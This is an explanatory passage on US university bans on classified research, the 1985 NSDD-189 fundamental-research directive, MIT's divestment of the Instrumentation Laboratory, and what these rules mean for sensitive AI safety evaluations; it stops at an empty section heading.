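# University bans on classified research and where sensitive AI safety work is done

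## What university secrecy rules cover, and what makes AI safety work sensitive

Many American universities refuse to do secret research on campus. Some adopted the rule during the Vietnam War, when students and faculty turned against university work for the Pentagon. Stanford passed its resolution against secret research in 1969, and in 1973 MIT gave up its Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for missiles. Harvard began refusing secret research earlier, and other universities accept secret contracts under certain conditions. Most of these rules concern contracts that let an outsider hold back results or decide who may work on a project.

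Research on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence now runs into the same rules. Some of it needs secrecy, either because the researchers use classified information or because their results could help someone cause mass harm. Much of this work is done in government bodies, companies and nonprofits. That may be because of the university rules, because companies control their own models, or because the government keeps its secrets in its own buildings. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what the rules forbid and how much the law would restrict even without them.

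### How the US government restricts information

Information is classified when a government official formally marks it confidential, secret or top secret, depending on whether they expect its disclosure to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. Presidents set the rules by executive order, and Ronald Reagan lowered the threshold for classification in 1982. Menn explained in *Research Battle Leads to Policy Flip*, published in the student newspaper the *Harvard Crimson* in October 1985, that officials no longer had to weigh the public's need for the information or point to "identifiable damage". A reasonable expectation of damage was enough, and officials were to classify information in borderline cases. Later presidents revised the tests again.

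The classification system covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced on its behalf. If a biologist working with private money finds a way to make a virus more dangerous, that finding is generally not classified.

To see classified information, a person needs a clearance and a "need to know". An employer or agency with secret work to do must sponsor the applicant for a clearance. Investigators then look into the applicant's finances, foreign ties and criminal record, and an agency decides. With few exceptions, only US citizens qualify, which is a problem for a university laboratory where half the doctoral students may come from abroad. Even a cleared person may see only what the job requires. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025), Bhaven Sampat of Arizona State University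 described how the office that ran American war science in the Second World War applied this limit by keeping people on one project from sharing information with people on another. Sampat has also studied the secrecy orders of those years. They kept sensitive technologies out of public view for a time, but firms moved their research away from the restricted categories, and effects on innovation in some areas lasted into the 1960s. This finding concerns companies in wartime, so it is only weak evidence of how university scientists behave.

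An organization needs its own approval, called a facility clearance. The government examines who owns and controls the organization, and its senior officer must personally obtain a clearance. If secret papers or computers are to stay on the premises, the government must also approve the safes, rooms and networks that hold them. A university that signs a secret contract therefore takes on obligations well beyond one professor's promise of secrecy. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, directs agencies to streamline clearances for both people and facilities, and to give federally funded researchers more contact with national security officials, at classified levels where appropriate.

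Under the Atomic Energy Act, first passed in 1946, information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, or the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, is Restricted Data. It is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, until an official declassifies it, whereas other information becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it. The courts have never settled how far this binds private people. The government sued the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979 to stop an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The question is relevant to AI because, on a literal reading of the law, a model that assembled a workable weapon design from open literature would have produced Restricted Data, even though nobody had leaked a secret.

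Controlled unclassified information is a much larger category than classified information, with looser rules. It covers unclassified government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires people to protect, such as technical data under export controls. Access does not require a clearance, but holders must keep the information on computer systems that meet set security standards and may share it only for a lawful government purpose. A research contract that involves such information can still exclude a foreign student from an unclassified project.

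### The 1985 directive on fundamental research

In the early 1980s, much research fell in a disputed area between open science and classified work. Federal agencies had begun applying export control law to universities, which had generally thought themselves exempt. The law forbids giving adversaries technology that advances the state of the art. Menn reported that in the fall of 1981 the State Department asked Harvard and several other universities to monitor visiting Chinese students, and that Harvard refused. The Defense Department asked some scientific conferences to bar non-citizens. Twelve scientific associations, together representing more than two million scholars, pledged to leave papers unpresented rather than screen their audiences.

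Agencies were also adding prepublication review to ordinary contracts, which gave the sponsor a right to read, delay or block results before they were published. Some of these contracts had no military purpose. Agencies offered Harvard contracts to study health policy and the economic development of cities that barred publication until the agency had approved the text. One clause from the National Institute of Education would have let a government officer review any statistical material for "accuracy of factual data and interpretation". When Harvard could not get such a clause removed, it turned the contract down.

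The agencies worried that the Soviet Union was collecting American technology. In 1982 the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation funded a National Academy of Sciences study of the problem, led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. Corson's group concluded that a significant transfer to the Soviet Union had taken place through many routes, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to it. The Pentagon was not persuaded, and shortly before the White House settled the matter, it published a report that the Soviet military was using open research from Harvard and other universities. Harvard officials dismissed the report as vague.

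On September 21, 1985, the White House issued the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, better known as National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. It depends on whether results are normally shared, regardless of how dangerous the subject is, so a study of a pathogen or of an attack on a computer system can be fundamental research.

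For research that meets the definition, the policy is that results stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and that classification is the means of control where national security requires it. Each agency must decide whether classification is appropriate before it awards a grant or contract, and must review its grants and contracts periodically afterward, so it can still classify work after the award. Agencies may not restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified, federally funded fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

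*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that universities were relieved, but warned that the directive and its accompanying memorandum to Cabinet officers left the administration a loophole. Even without the memorandum, the exception for statutes is wide, because it covers export control laws.

In practice the export rules came to follow the directive, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) explains. Ordinarily, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, a "deemed export", and may require a license. Technology that arises from fundamental research is exempt from the controls on goods with both civil and military uses, but only if the researchers intend to publish and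 "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". A professor who signs a contract giving the sponsor a veto over publication may therefore lose the exemption for that project, and may then need a license to explain the work to a foreign student. Universities thus have a legal reason to refuse such clauses, apart from any commitment to openness.

The same condition means the directive can do little by itself. It protects research that people ordinarily publish. Once a university agrees to restrict publication, it becomes hard to maintain that the work is fundamental research, and the work loses its protection. Where the middle ground is empty, it is largely because universities refuse to sign agreements with such restrictions.

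NSDD-189 is still in force in 2026. According to the National Academies, Ashton Carter, then an under secretary of defense, reaffirmed it in a 2010 memorandum. COGR, an association of research universities, reported in 2025 that the Defense Department had again reaffirmed its commitment to the directive. NSPM-33, the research security memorandum that the White House (2021) issued in the last days of Donald Trump's first term, also uses its definition. In March 2026, Mayer Brown's lawyers called the directive "still-current" but thought its premise that openness at American universities is a strategic advantage was under pressure.

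Pressure on open university research comes mostly from rules about partners and people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies*, these measures generally apply to research whose results would typically appear in the open literature, as distinct from classified work and later-stage development. A defense law for 2025 bars Pentagon funding for universities that do fundamental research with certain listed foreign entities, according to the university association AAU. *Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* (2026), from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), guides security reviews of proposals already picked for possible funding. The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of Jan 12, 2026* (2026) reports that the department tightened its limits on work with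 foreign entities in January and increased its annual reviews. The White House strategy of August includes a ban on fundamental research funding to "high-risk entities" and, where appropriate, continuous monitoring of funded projects.

The directive makes an exception for statutes, so it allows a ban that Congress has enacted. Department reviews are harder to reconcile with its rule against restricting the conduct of unclassified research, though officials can answer that they are choosing whom to fund, which they were always free to do. This legal distinction matters less to researchers than to lawyers. Theresa Mayer of Carnegie Mellon told the National Academies workshop that security reviews create "extreme anxiety", especially among international researchers, and that faculty did not understand what would be acceptable in future after reviewers flagged their joint publications.

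Controlled unclassified information is harder to reconcile with the directive because the label restricts results. The National Academies observed that its introduction "has blurred the lines". When an agency applies the label to a project's results, it restricts them without classifying them, which the White House tried to rule out in 1985.

### Rules against secrecy and rules against military purpose

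The directive sets out what restrictions federal agencies may impose. Universities decide in their own rules whether to accept secret work. These rules come in two types that people often confuse. A rule against secrecy, or openness policy, requires that researchers be free to publish and that every member of the research group be able to take part. A rule against military purpose bars work for weapons or armed forces, whether or not the results are published.

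Harvard's rules in 1985 show the difference between banning secrecy and banning military work. They forbade classified research and any other work whose results the sponsor could keep from circulating freely. That year the Pentagon was looking for scientists to work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, and was considering whether to withhold publication rights. Harvard and other universities objected, and officials said they would drop the idea for basic research. Candace Corvey, who ran Harvard's Office of Sponsored Research, told Menn that no Harvard professor had yet taken the money, but that they were free to now that the restriction was gone. Harvard's rules therefore allowed missile defense research but not a health policy study with an approval clause, while a rule against military purpose would have done the opposite.

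Most people who object to weapons research would not object to an AI safety project that aims to stop a chatbot from helping terrorists. But under a rule against secrecy, the university looks at the project's contract, and its protective aim counts for little.

Harvard's refusal to do secret government work was unrelated to the Vietnam War. In 1955 McGeorge Bundy, dean of the Faculty of Arts and Sciences and later national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, restated the refusal before a Senate subcommittee. It was the university's first policy statement on such work since 1946. Bundy, who was not hostile to the military, argued that professors contributed more to national security through open studies than through secret ones, and that classified contracts could easily "contaminate" the freedom a university depends on.

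Most of Bundy's argument to the senators was about who could do secret work. He said a university appoints scholars for their excellence and does not much mind their politics or manners, so it will naturally have distinguished members "who would never fit into the secret places of government". If the university accepts secret work, someone must decide which professors may do it. The university cannot choose without dividing its faculty, and the government would choose by standards that have little to do with scholarship. This is an objection to security clearances, and it would apply equally to secret research on a vaccine.

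A 1974 Harvard faculty report said the university would accept no research that carried a security classification, required personnel to hold security clearances or otherwise prevented publication. Harvard University's *Openness in Research* (2014) repeats the ban on classified research and adds that the university will sign no agreement that gives the sponsor approval over publications or conceals the sponsor's identity or the contract's existence. A sponsor may review a manuscript up to thirty days in advance to look for patentable material or its own confidential information, but may not unilaterally require changes.

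Some bans have exceptions, and one seems to fit hazardous AI research. Harvard has one of the country's oldest bans on classified research, but its written policy allows rare departures from its principles on publication, classification and foreign participation for sensitive areas of technology "where the immediate distribution of research results would be inappropriate". The research must be crucially important to Harvard's mission, and Harvard expects restricted projects never to be more than a small fraction of the university's research.

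### Four kinds of sensitive AI safety work

AI safety work is research and testing meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their makers did not intend. Most of it raises no question of secrecy. Researchers publish methods for finding out how a model arrives at its answers, or for training it to refuse dangerous requests, as other computer scientists publish their methods. The sensitive work is largely hazardous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help someone do serious harm with, for example, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons. The companies that build the models run these tests, as do government bodies such as the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Four things can make AI safety work sensitive.

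Some AI safety work involves classified information. Testing whether a model will reveal how to build a nuclear weapon requires someone who knows the real designs to judge whether its answers are correct. Those designs are Restricted Data, so the questions, the marking scheme and the model's more accurate answers may be secret too. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, has run tests of this sort on Anthropic's models. Such work needs people with security clearances and an approved place to do it, whatever rules universities set.

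An information hazard is true information whose spread could enable harm, whether or not an official has marked it as sensitive. For example, a group that measures how well a chatbot can guide a novice through growing a dangerous pathogen ends up with a record of which requests got past the model's safeguards and which steps it gave good advice on. That record would be useful to an attacker. If the group has accepted no outside restrictions, it can choose to withhold the details. A policy such as Harvard's allows this, because it protects investigators' right to publish but doesn't require them to.

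An outside researcher who wants to examine a model before its release, or to see its inner workings, must usually sign a confidentiality agreement, and the company will want to read the report before it is published. Universities have long dealt with similar demands from other industries. Naomi Schrag of Columbia told the National Academies workshop that her university does only fundamental research and lets no third party censor it. It does let corporate sponsors read manuscripts and remove intellectual property they developed before the collaboration. Schrag compared this to protecting the data that go into a project while leaving the results unrestricted. The two are harder to separate with an AI model. If a researcher discovers that a certain kind of request makes an unreleased model misbehave, the discovery is a research result, but the company may well regard it as confidential information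 about its product.

**Sponsor controls short of classification.** A defense agency might pay a university group to look for ways to fool an AI system that helps officers plan operations, under a contract that designates any weakness the group finds as controlled unclassified information. Nothing in the project would be classified, but the group could not publish without permission, and a doctoral student could not count on using the work in a thesis. The restriction goes against the intention of NSDD-189 if the work is fundamental research, but once the university has signed the contract, the agency can argue that the work is no longer fundamental research.

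A single project can be sensitive in several ways without involving classified information. A government might hire a university team to test the biological capabilities of a company's unreleased model, under a contract that requires the government to approve the final report. The results would be hazardous, the model would be confidential and the government would control the report. A university that refused only classified contracts could accept the job, while one that also refused approval clauses would have to renegotiate the contract, seek an exception or decline.

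## MIT and the Instrumentation Laboratory, 1969 to 1973

In the late 1960s MIT received more money from the Pentagon than any other American university. Time's *M.I.T. and the Pentagon*, published in November 1969, gave the previous year's total as $108 million. About $17 million of it paid for research on campus, which was generally unclassified work in fields such as computing and was hardly affected by the campus dispute. Most of the rest went to the Instrumentation Laboratory in Cambridge and Lincoln Laboratory in suburban Lexington, two special laboratories that MIT ran separately from its academic departments. They worked mainly for the military, and most of their military work was classified. In the 1969 fiscal year they accounted for almost 70 percent of MIT's total research spending of $176 million.

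After a year of protests, MIT tried to shift both the Instrumentation Laboratory and Lincoln Laboratory toward civilian problems. It then kept Lincoln but gave up the Instrumentation Laboratory, which became an independent nonprofit corporation on July 1, 1973. Because the Instrumentation Laboratory survived the separation, researchers can compare its work before and after to study whether a university that gives up secret work reduces that work or only moves it.

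### What the laboratory did

Charles Stark Draper, an aeronautical engineer, founded the laboratory in the early 1930s while teaching a course on aircraft instruments at MIT. In the Second World War it designed a Navy gunsight that let a gunner on a rolling ship follow an aircraft by eye while the gun aimed at where the aircraft would be when the shell arrived.

After the war the laboratory specialized in inertial guidance, a way of steering a vehicle without any outside signal. Gyroscopes measure changes in the vehicle's direction, and accelerometers measure changes in its velocity. The system adds up these changes from a known starting point to calculate the vehicle's position. Small errors accumulate, so the instruments have to be extremely accurate. *Draper at 25*, the laboratory's own anniversary history by Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, describes a bomber that flew from Massachusetts to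 Los Angeles on such a system in 1953. The flight took twelve and a half hours, and the pilot touched the controls once.

Inertial guidance suited missiles because it didn't rely on radio commands from the ground, which had steered the earliest ballistic missiles and which an enemy could jam. The laboratory designed or advised on inertial guidance for several Air Force missiles, and in 1957 the Navy hired it to design the guidance for Polaris, a nuclear missile that a submarine could launch from under water. The laboratory also designed the guidance for Polaris's successor, Poseidon, which carried several warheads, and for the Apollo spacecraft. When a faulty switch on Apollo 14 began sending abort signals to the guidance computer in 1971, the laboratory's engineers had to find a workaround quickly.

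The laboratory was what Morgan and colleagues call the design agent for the Navy's missiles. It completed the design, built prototypes for flight tests, and had industry build further sets, which it also tested. It then certified the drawings and manufacturing processes that the Navy used to buy systems from industry. This work was much closer to a weapon than a physicist's research on how gyroscopes drift may be, and much of the later argument at MIT was about that closeness.

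The laboratory received about $27 million a year from the Pentagon, half its budget, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy*. That was more defense money than all the research on MIT's campus received.

Time reported that MIT's administration had virtually no control over which projects the Instrumentation Laboratory and Lincoln Laboratory took on. The Army, the Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency ARPA advised on Lincoln's program through a joint committee. Both laboratories nevertheless had close ties with the faculty. Draper had become head of MIT's aeronautical engineering department in 1951, and professors from the department gave the Instrumentation Laboratory general direction and used its work in their teaching. At Lincoln, three senior professors were heads or associate heads of technical divisions in 1970–71.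 MIT's *Report of the President* (1972), which covers that academic year, also reports that 27 former Lincoln employees were on the faculty.

### The protests and the Pounds Panel

On March 4, 1969, scientists and students at MIT held a day of protest against the military use of science. Students in the Science Action Coordinating Committee wanted a strike by researchers. The faculty formed the Union of Concerned Scientists and persuaded the administration to endorse a campus-wide day of reflection on science and its responsibilities. Students could attend the talks or strike. A review of a book of the talks, carried by the history website Bunk, calls the event the most palatable form of protest the faculty could think of. In April, radical students marched on the Instrumentation Laboratory.

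The laboratories' radical opponents held that a university should do no research aimed at killing people. Moderate students and professors objected that the laboratories' secrecy violated the principle of free inquiry, an objection that applied equally to all classified work, at Lincoln as well as at the Instrumentation Laboratory. According to Time, the moderates' more basic complaint was that the special laboratories had drawn MIT's talent away from housing, pollution and transportation. MIT could meet that complaint without ending secrecy or weapons research if someone paid for more civilian work.

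That spring MIT's president, Howard Johnson, appointed a Review Panel on Special Laboratories, usually called the Pounds Panel after its chairman, William Pounds, dean of MIT's management school. Its 22 members included professors, students and administrators, among them the linguist Noam Chomsky, already a prominent opponent of the war. According to the archival description in AIP's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology Standing Committee on Special Laboratories records*, Johnson asked the panel what the laboratories meant for MIT's "prime responsibility for education and research" and for its duty of service to the nation.

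The panel issued a first report in May 1969 and a final one in October. It advised MIT to keep both laboratories, gradually start new programs of domestic and social research there, and reduce secret military work. It also said the laboratories should turn down "projects involving the actual development of a prototype weapons system", except in a grave national emergency. It proposed a standing committee of professors, students and laboratory staff to advise MIT's president on which projects to accept or continue.

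The panel's firmest recommendation was to limit how far a laboratory could take the development of a weapon. A laboratory could continue studying how to make gyroscopes more accurate, in secret if necessary, but could not build the guidance set for a new missile. Lincoln Laboratory, which did more general research on radar and communications, could accept this limit fairly easily. But it threatened the main business of the Instrumentation Laboratory, which had made its name by building and testing prototypes.

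Several members attached their own statements. Chomsky agreed that MIT should keep the laboratories but wanted tighter limits. He thought they should take no part in counterinsurgency, offensive military action or the development of weapons systems, and should restrict their military research to purely defensive and deterrent systems. He has since explained in interviews that he saw little point in a formal separation, because the same people would do the same work under another name. If the laboratory stayed in the middle of the campus, it would remain visible and students could keep protesting against it.

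Chomsky's standard would have left much room for disagreement. The Navy valued its submarine missiles because they were a deterrent that the Soviet Union could not easily destroy. Opponents of Poseidon thought that putting several warheads on each missile would speed up the arms race. Both sides could have claimed to be applying his test. But his prediction about separation was specific enough to check against later events.

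In October the faculty voted 450 to 11 to put the panel's recommendations, which kept MIT's ties with the laboratories, into effect on a trial basis. Johnson told the meeting that MIT was "at a point of policy change" in its direction of the laboratories. The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Professors Vote to Maintain Tie With Defense* reported that he also announced that the Instrumentation Laboratory's contract for Polaris and Poseidon guidance would not be renewed. He was unsure whether MIT could find enough money for the civilian programs, and warned that if it could not, it might have to sever its ties with the laboratories completely.

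Accounts of the standing committee's origin differ. According to The Crimson, Johnson announced in October 1969 that he had one, but the archival description dates the faculty's vote to appoint it to May 1970.

### The failure to find civilian money

MIT's governing board, the Corporation, also acted in October. It said MIT would accept no new contracts for weapons or weapons development, but it left MIT free to keep improving technology that the military could use. Later reports that the board had barred all military research from the laboratory overstated the decision.

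Draper thought the policy was wrong. He told reporters that he had no objection to starting a laboratory for urban problems, and asked, "But why tear down what we've already built up?" He also predicted that without money for civilian projects some investigators would leave MIT for better-paid jobs. MIT announced that he was retiring as director. Charles Miller, the 40-year-old chairman of civil engineering, who had applied computers to the study of urban systems, would replace him on January 1, 1970. Draper, however, told the *New York Times*, "I was fired." The laboratory's later history, Draper's *50 Years as an Independent Engineering Innovation Nonprofit* (2023), reprints the remark.

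Before Miller took over, a private memorandum he had written to Johnson became public, casting doubt on the commitment to conversion that his appointment had seemed to show. The memorandum concerned a $1 million Ford Foundation grant, which MIT was about to announce as money for converting the special laboratories. Miller wrote that the Urban Systems Laboratory, MIT's main center for civilian research, was $500,000 short and would soon have to phase out its support for faculty and students. He expected professors and students to conclude that the administration had its priorities wrong and was reacting to radicals. It would be a mistake, he wrote, to ignore the center's needs "while giving a misleading illusion of 'converting' the I-lab".

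The November Action Coalition, a group of radical organizations planning to obstruct the laboratory, gave the memorandum to the press as proof that conversion was a fraud. Sternhell reported in *M. I. T. Labs to Continue War Research, Says NAC* that the group said the memorandum had come anonymously in the mail, but that one of its leaders later admitted it came from Johnson's office. Miller replied that the radicals had misread a note about a short-term problem, and that there was more than one way to convert a laboratory.

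The text supports Miller's narrow complaint about which laboratory would get help first, but the sums involved weaken his case. The Ford grant was a single payment of $1 million, while the Instrumentation Laboratory received $27 million every year from the Pentagon. MIT could not cover a half-million-dollar gap at the civilian center it already had, so it had little prospect of paying nearly two thousand people at the Instrumentation Laboratory to do similar work. Draper, on the other side, had made much the same point when he warned that investigators would leave.

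In November, 375 members of the coalition blocked an entrance to one of the laboratory's buildings for three hours. Several hundred police officers, some with shotguns and dogs, dispersed them.

On May 20, 1970, Johnson announced that MIT would give up the laboratory. According to The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs*, he said the decision rested heavily on the Corporation's action of the previous October. Once MIT had refused new weapons contracts and failed to find civilian ones on the same scale, it could either let the laboratory decline or give it up. The Pounds Panel had advised neither course. Before the faculty voted, Johnson had told them that giving up the laboratory was his fallback.

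### From division to independent corporation

On June 1, 1970, the laboratory became a separate division of MIT, named the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory. A twelve-member board, elected by the executive committee of the MIT Corporation, set its policy. Albert Hill, MIT's vice president for research, was chairman. Draper, whom MIT had removed as director a few months earlier, was president and helped arrange the laboratory's departure.

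The board set three objectives: a future that suited the laboratory's staff and sponsors, enough compensation to spare MIT a "potentially critical financial impact", and reasonable speed. Reducing military work was not an objective. At the time of the announcement, MIT had spoken of transferring the laboratory to corporate owners, but by the spring of 1971 the board had decided on a new nonprofit corporation. The laboratory had little of value in buildings, equipment or patents. Its value lay in its staff, and the board thought they would keep more intellectual freedom without shareholders. Military sponsors also valued the laboratory's advice on what to buy from industry and whether cheaper designs would still work, which a company with products to sell could not give as credibly.

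MIT and the laboratory agreed at this stage to continue, and "perhaps" enhance, their exchanges in teaching and research after the separation. The laboratory also hired Brigadier General Robert Duffy as vice president. He was about to retire as vice commander of the Air Force organization that managed missile and space systems, which made him a sensible choice for a laboratory that intended to stay in missile guidance. He was president of the independent laboratory from 1973 to 1987.

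The laboratory became independent three years after the decision. MIT attributed the delay partly to the need to keep the laboratory sound during the transition and partly to a general decline in its main line of work.

### Why MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory

Lincoln was at least as large a source of secret defense work as the Instrumentation Laboratory. Subtracting the Instrumentation Laboratory's share from the Pentagon's off-campus money leaves about $64 million a year, which agrees with what Lincoln spent in the 1970 fiscal year. When Johnson announced the divestment, Hill said MIT was keeping Lincoln because its work was "not so close to the hardware". This matches the panel's distinction between research and the development of prototypes.

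Neither secrecy nor closeness to the Vietnam War can explain the difference. Both laboratories did mostly classified military work. Lincoln had developed a radar that could detect Viet Cong fighters through jungle foliage, while the Instrumentation Laboratory worked on Poseidon, a nuclear missile that nobody proposed to fire in Vietnam, so a student who objected specifically to the war had good reason to start with Lincoln.

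Location and money probably also influenced MIT's decision to keep Lincoln, though MIT did not give them as reasons. The Instrumentation Laboratory was beside the campus in Cambridge, within easy reach of marches and blockades, while Lincoln was miles away in Lexington. Sponsors of the special laboratories also paid a share of MIT's general expenses. The Draper board was already worried about losing one laboratory, and losing both would have been much harder on MIT's budget.

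Lincoln's managers also made a visible effort to find civilian work. In 1970–71 the number of people working on air traffic control rose from 10 to 28, with about half of the support coming from outside the Defense Department. The laboratory received federal health money for a joint project with a Boston hospital that used computerized instructions to let medical aides handle routine visits. It also began adapting lasers developed for the Air Force to measure air pollution. MIT acknowledged that such projects were a small fraction of Lincoln's total effort, so the laboratory did not become a civilian one under university management, at least in the first year.

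The standing committee did preserve a way to ask about the work. It met four times that year, including three meetings to review Lincoln's technical programs. Lincoln's managers found the meetings "generally helpful, stimulating, and harmonious". Because the managers were the people under review, their praise may mean that the committee was sensible or that it was mild.

MIT also kept its ties to the Pentagon on campus. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 limited defense funding to research with direct military relevance, and universities feared losing support for basic science. MIT reported that the effect was smaller than it had feared, and that total research spending on campus rose from $58 million to about $62 million, though inflation accounted for some of the increase.

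MIT gave up the Instrumentation Laboratory under a limited rule against military purpose, which covered only weapons development and would not bar most secret AI safety work. The moderates' demand for free inquiry amounted to a rule against secrecy, and MIT would have had to give up Lincoln Laboratory as well if it had acted on that demand.

### Whether the weapons work stopped

The laboratory continued its weapons work while MIT still owned it. During 1970–71, its first year as a separate division, it tested a new generation of guidance instruments and gave its sponsor manufacturing information so that industry could begin producing them in small numbers. It also continued testing SABRE, an Air Force system that could guide a missile through launch and reentry, and reported that Poseidon's guidance was performing well on submarine patrols. The Corporation had already refused new weapons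 contracts, but the refusal did not cover existing ones. Johnson's decision on the Polaris and Poseidon contract probably had little effect either, since the first Poseidon with the laboratory's guidance had flown in 1968 and much of the design work must have been finished.

After independence the laboratory designed the guidance for the next submarine missile, Trident. Morgan and colleagues describe its role as the Navy's design agent as continuous over more than forty years and five generations of guidance systems. Theirs is a company history, which has an interest in stressing continuity with the founder, but the laboratory's opponents agreed on this point. Wiltshire reported in *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection* (1980) that protesters picketed every week over its work on nuclear weapons. She quoted the 1979 annual report, which lists the Trident I and cruise missiles and says that the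 laboratory's "principal endeavor continues to be the application of inertial guidance technology" to strategic systems. In 2023 the laboratory's chief executive still named strategic deterrence among its main services to the nation.

The laboratory shrank around the time of the separation. In 1970–71 it spent or committed $46 million, about 8 percent less than the year before, and its staff, including students, fell by about 10 percent to 1,714. Spending at Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT was keeping, fell by almost the same proportion that year, from $64 million to $59 million, so divestment may not explain Draper's decline. Part of the decline came from NASA cutbacks as the Apollo program neared its end.

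For the following year, Lincoln expected to spend about $70 million, while Draper could count on only $42.8 million, though it hoped to win enough new work to stay level. Some sponsors may have hesitated to sign contracts with a laboratory whose legal future was unsettled. If so, the separation reduced its work for a while. The Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Draper Lab, Massachusetts* gives a peak of about 2,000 employees before the separation and around 1,400 at some later date. But the laboratory also went through difficult years after the Cold War, and the figures do not show how much of the fall happened in the 1970s.

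The claim that divestment moved the secret work without reducing it is therefore close to the truth, but in one respect it understates the effect of divestment. If MIT had kept the laboratory and held to its policy of refusing new weapons contracts, missile guidance work there would have shrunk as the old contracts ran out, whether or not civilian work replaced it. Separation freed the laboratory from that policy. If MIT had let the laboratory run down, the Navy and Air Force would probably have found other designers, since industry already built the systems and Draper's engineers could have moved to companies. But assembling such a team again would have taken time, and divestment let the sponsors keep the team they knew.

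The work also may not have moved far. The independent laboratory stayed in Cambridge, close to MIT. In 1980 a third of its directors had an MIT affiliation, and Wiltshire reported that more than 300 MIT students had worked, studied or done research there in the previous year. In 1970–71, when the laboratory was still part of MIT, it had counted 349 students with significant educational contact. The two counts may define contact differently, but there is no sign in them that separation kept students out of a weapons laboratory.

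This supports Chomsky's prediction that the formal relationship would change but the work would not. The evidence is mixed on his other point, that the work would be harder to see. MIT's 1980 catalogue described student opportunities at Draper as "guidance control of aerospace and marine vehicles", while the annual report named the missiles. John Stewart, an MIT graduate student in technology and policy, told Wiltshire that students who went to work there should be better informed about the moral implications. MIT no longer had a committee to review the laboratory's projects.

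Some opponents of military research, however, believed that separation made scrutiny easier. *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*, a retrospective article in the activist scientists' magazine Science for the People, argues that for a time military work either left the universities or had a more obvious relationship to them, which helped people examine the moral and political questions. The weekly pickets at Draper fit that view, since a missile guidance laboratory with its own name was hard to mistake for a university department. The article adds that the controversy began to fade in the mid-1970s.

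MIT gained distance from responsibility for the weapons. Brooks (1973), in *A Report from the Front*, asked whether work on missiles with several warheads implied that the institution endorsed their deployment. If it did, MIT had a reason to give up the laboratory even though the missiles would be built anyway, just as a person may refuse a job knowing that someone else will take it. Otherwise, MIT had given up its say over the laboratory for very little. MIT never applied the same reasoning to Lincoln Laboratory, which it still manages. A faculty committee noted in *In the Public Interest* (2002) that MIT's policy on classified research distinguishes between work done at Lincoln and work done on campus.

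## MIT's campus rule since 1975

After the Instrumentation Laboratory became independent in 1973, MIT still ran Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the military work was secret. In 1975, MIT published a rule that any classified project in its academic departments and laboratories needed prior approval from the provost, the chief academic officer. Lincoln was exempt. With some additions, the rule is now Section 14.2 of MIT's Policies and Procedures, titled "Open Research and Free Interchange of Information".

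### How the rule developed

MIT had been uneasy about secret contracts since the Second World War. Its 2002 faculty report, *In the Public Interest*, traces the policy through editions of the manual. The 1945 edition warned that limits on publication might be incompatible with the idea of an educational institution, and allowed long-lasting limits only for "exceptional and important reasons". The 1952 edition permitted new classified contracts only in a national emergency. By 1961 the policy called such contracts contrary to a basic objective of any university, but accepted that they would still be needed for some time.

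Meanwhile, MIT was reducing secret work on campus. James Killian, its president from 1948 to 1959, did not think such work belonged in Cambridge, and in the 1950s MIT transferred classified projects from its electronics laboratory to Lincoln Laboratory. The Center for International Studies, a social science institute, decided in the 1960s to phase out its own classified projects, and in 1972 MIT dismantled the last room there that held secret files. The 1975 rule therefore probably stopped little ongoing work, and its main effect was to make such work hard to restart.

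Under the 1975 text, MIT could approve a secret project if officials judged it "highly constructive" after weighing the advantages and disadvantages for the academic program and the nation. In 1990 MIT made the test stricter. The area of work must now be "crucially important to MIT's educational mission", and the exception must be "demonstrably necessary for the national good". These two conditions are in tension. A project that is secret for good reason may easily be necessary for the nation, but the fewer students who can see it, the harder it is to argue that it matters to their education.

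The 1990 revision also extended the policy beyond classification. MIT's August 2025 export compliance plan quotes the current text (MIT, 2025). As a general policy, MIT does no classified research on campus and accepts no project there whose results need a sponsor's permission before publication. Foreign students and scholars, once at MIT, must not "be singled out for restriction" in their access to its teaching and research. The provost must approve any departure from these principles.

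The rule applies to companies as well as government agencies. Under the guidelines in force in 2002, a corporate sponsor could not approve or alter results. It had thirty to sixty days to check the results for patentable material or its own confidential information, and the review normally had to end within ninety days. MIT would not accept a project if students had to see a company's confidential information to take part, and it would not require students to sign nondisclosure agreements.

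The wording has changed little since 1990, but the way MIT handles exceptions has. The 2025 plan quotes the requirement for the provost's approval, yet it has the vice president for research approve exceptions for work with export-controlled technology. The researcher agrees to a Technology Control Plan, which sets out how the laboratory will keep the controlled equipment or data from foreign nationals who lack a license. These exceptions limit who may handle equipment or data the project uses and are meant to let fundamental research proceed, which is very different from approving secret results. When MIT's contract staff cannot negotiate away a sponsor's restrictions on access or publication, MIT declines the project or suggests that it go off campus.

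### The 2002 review

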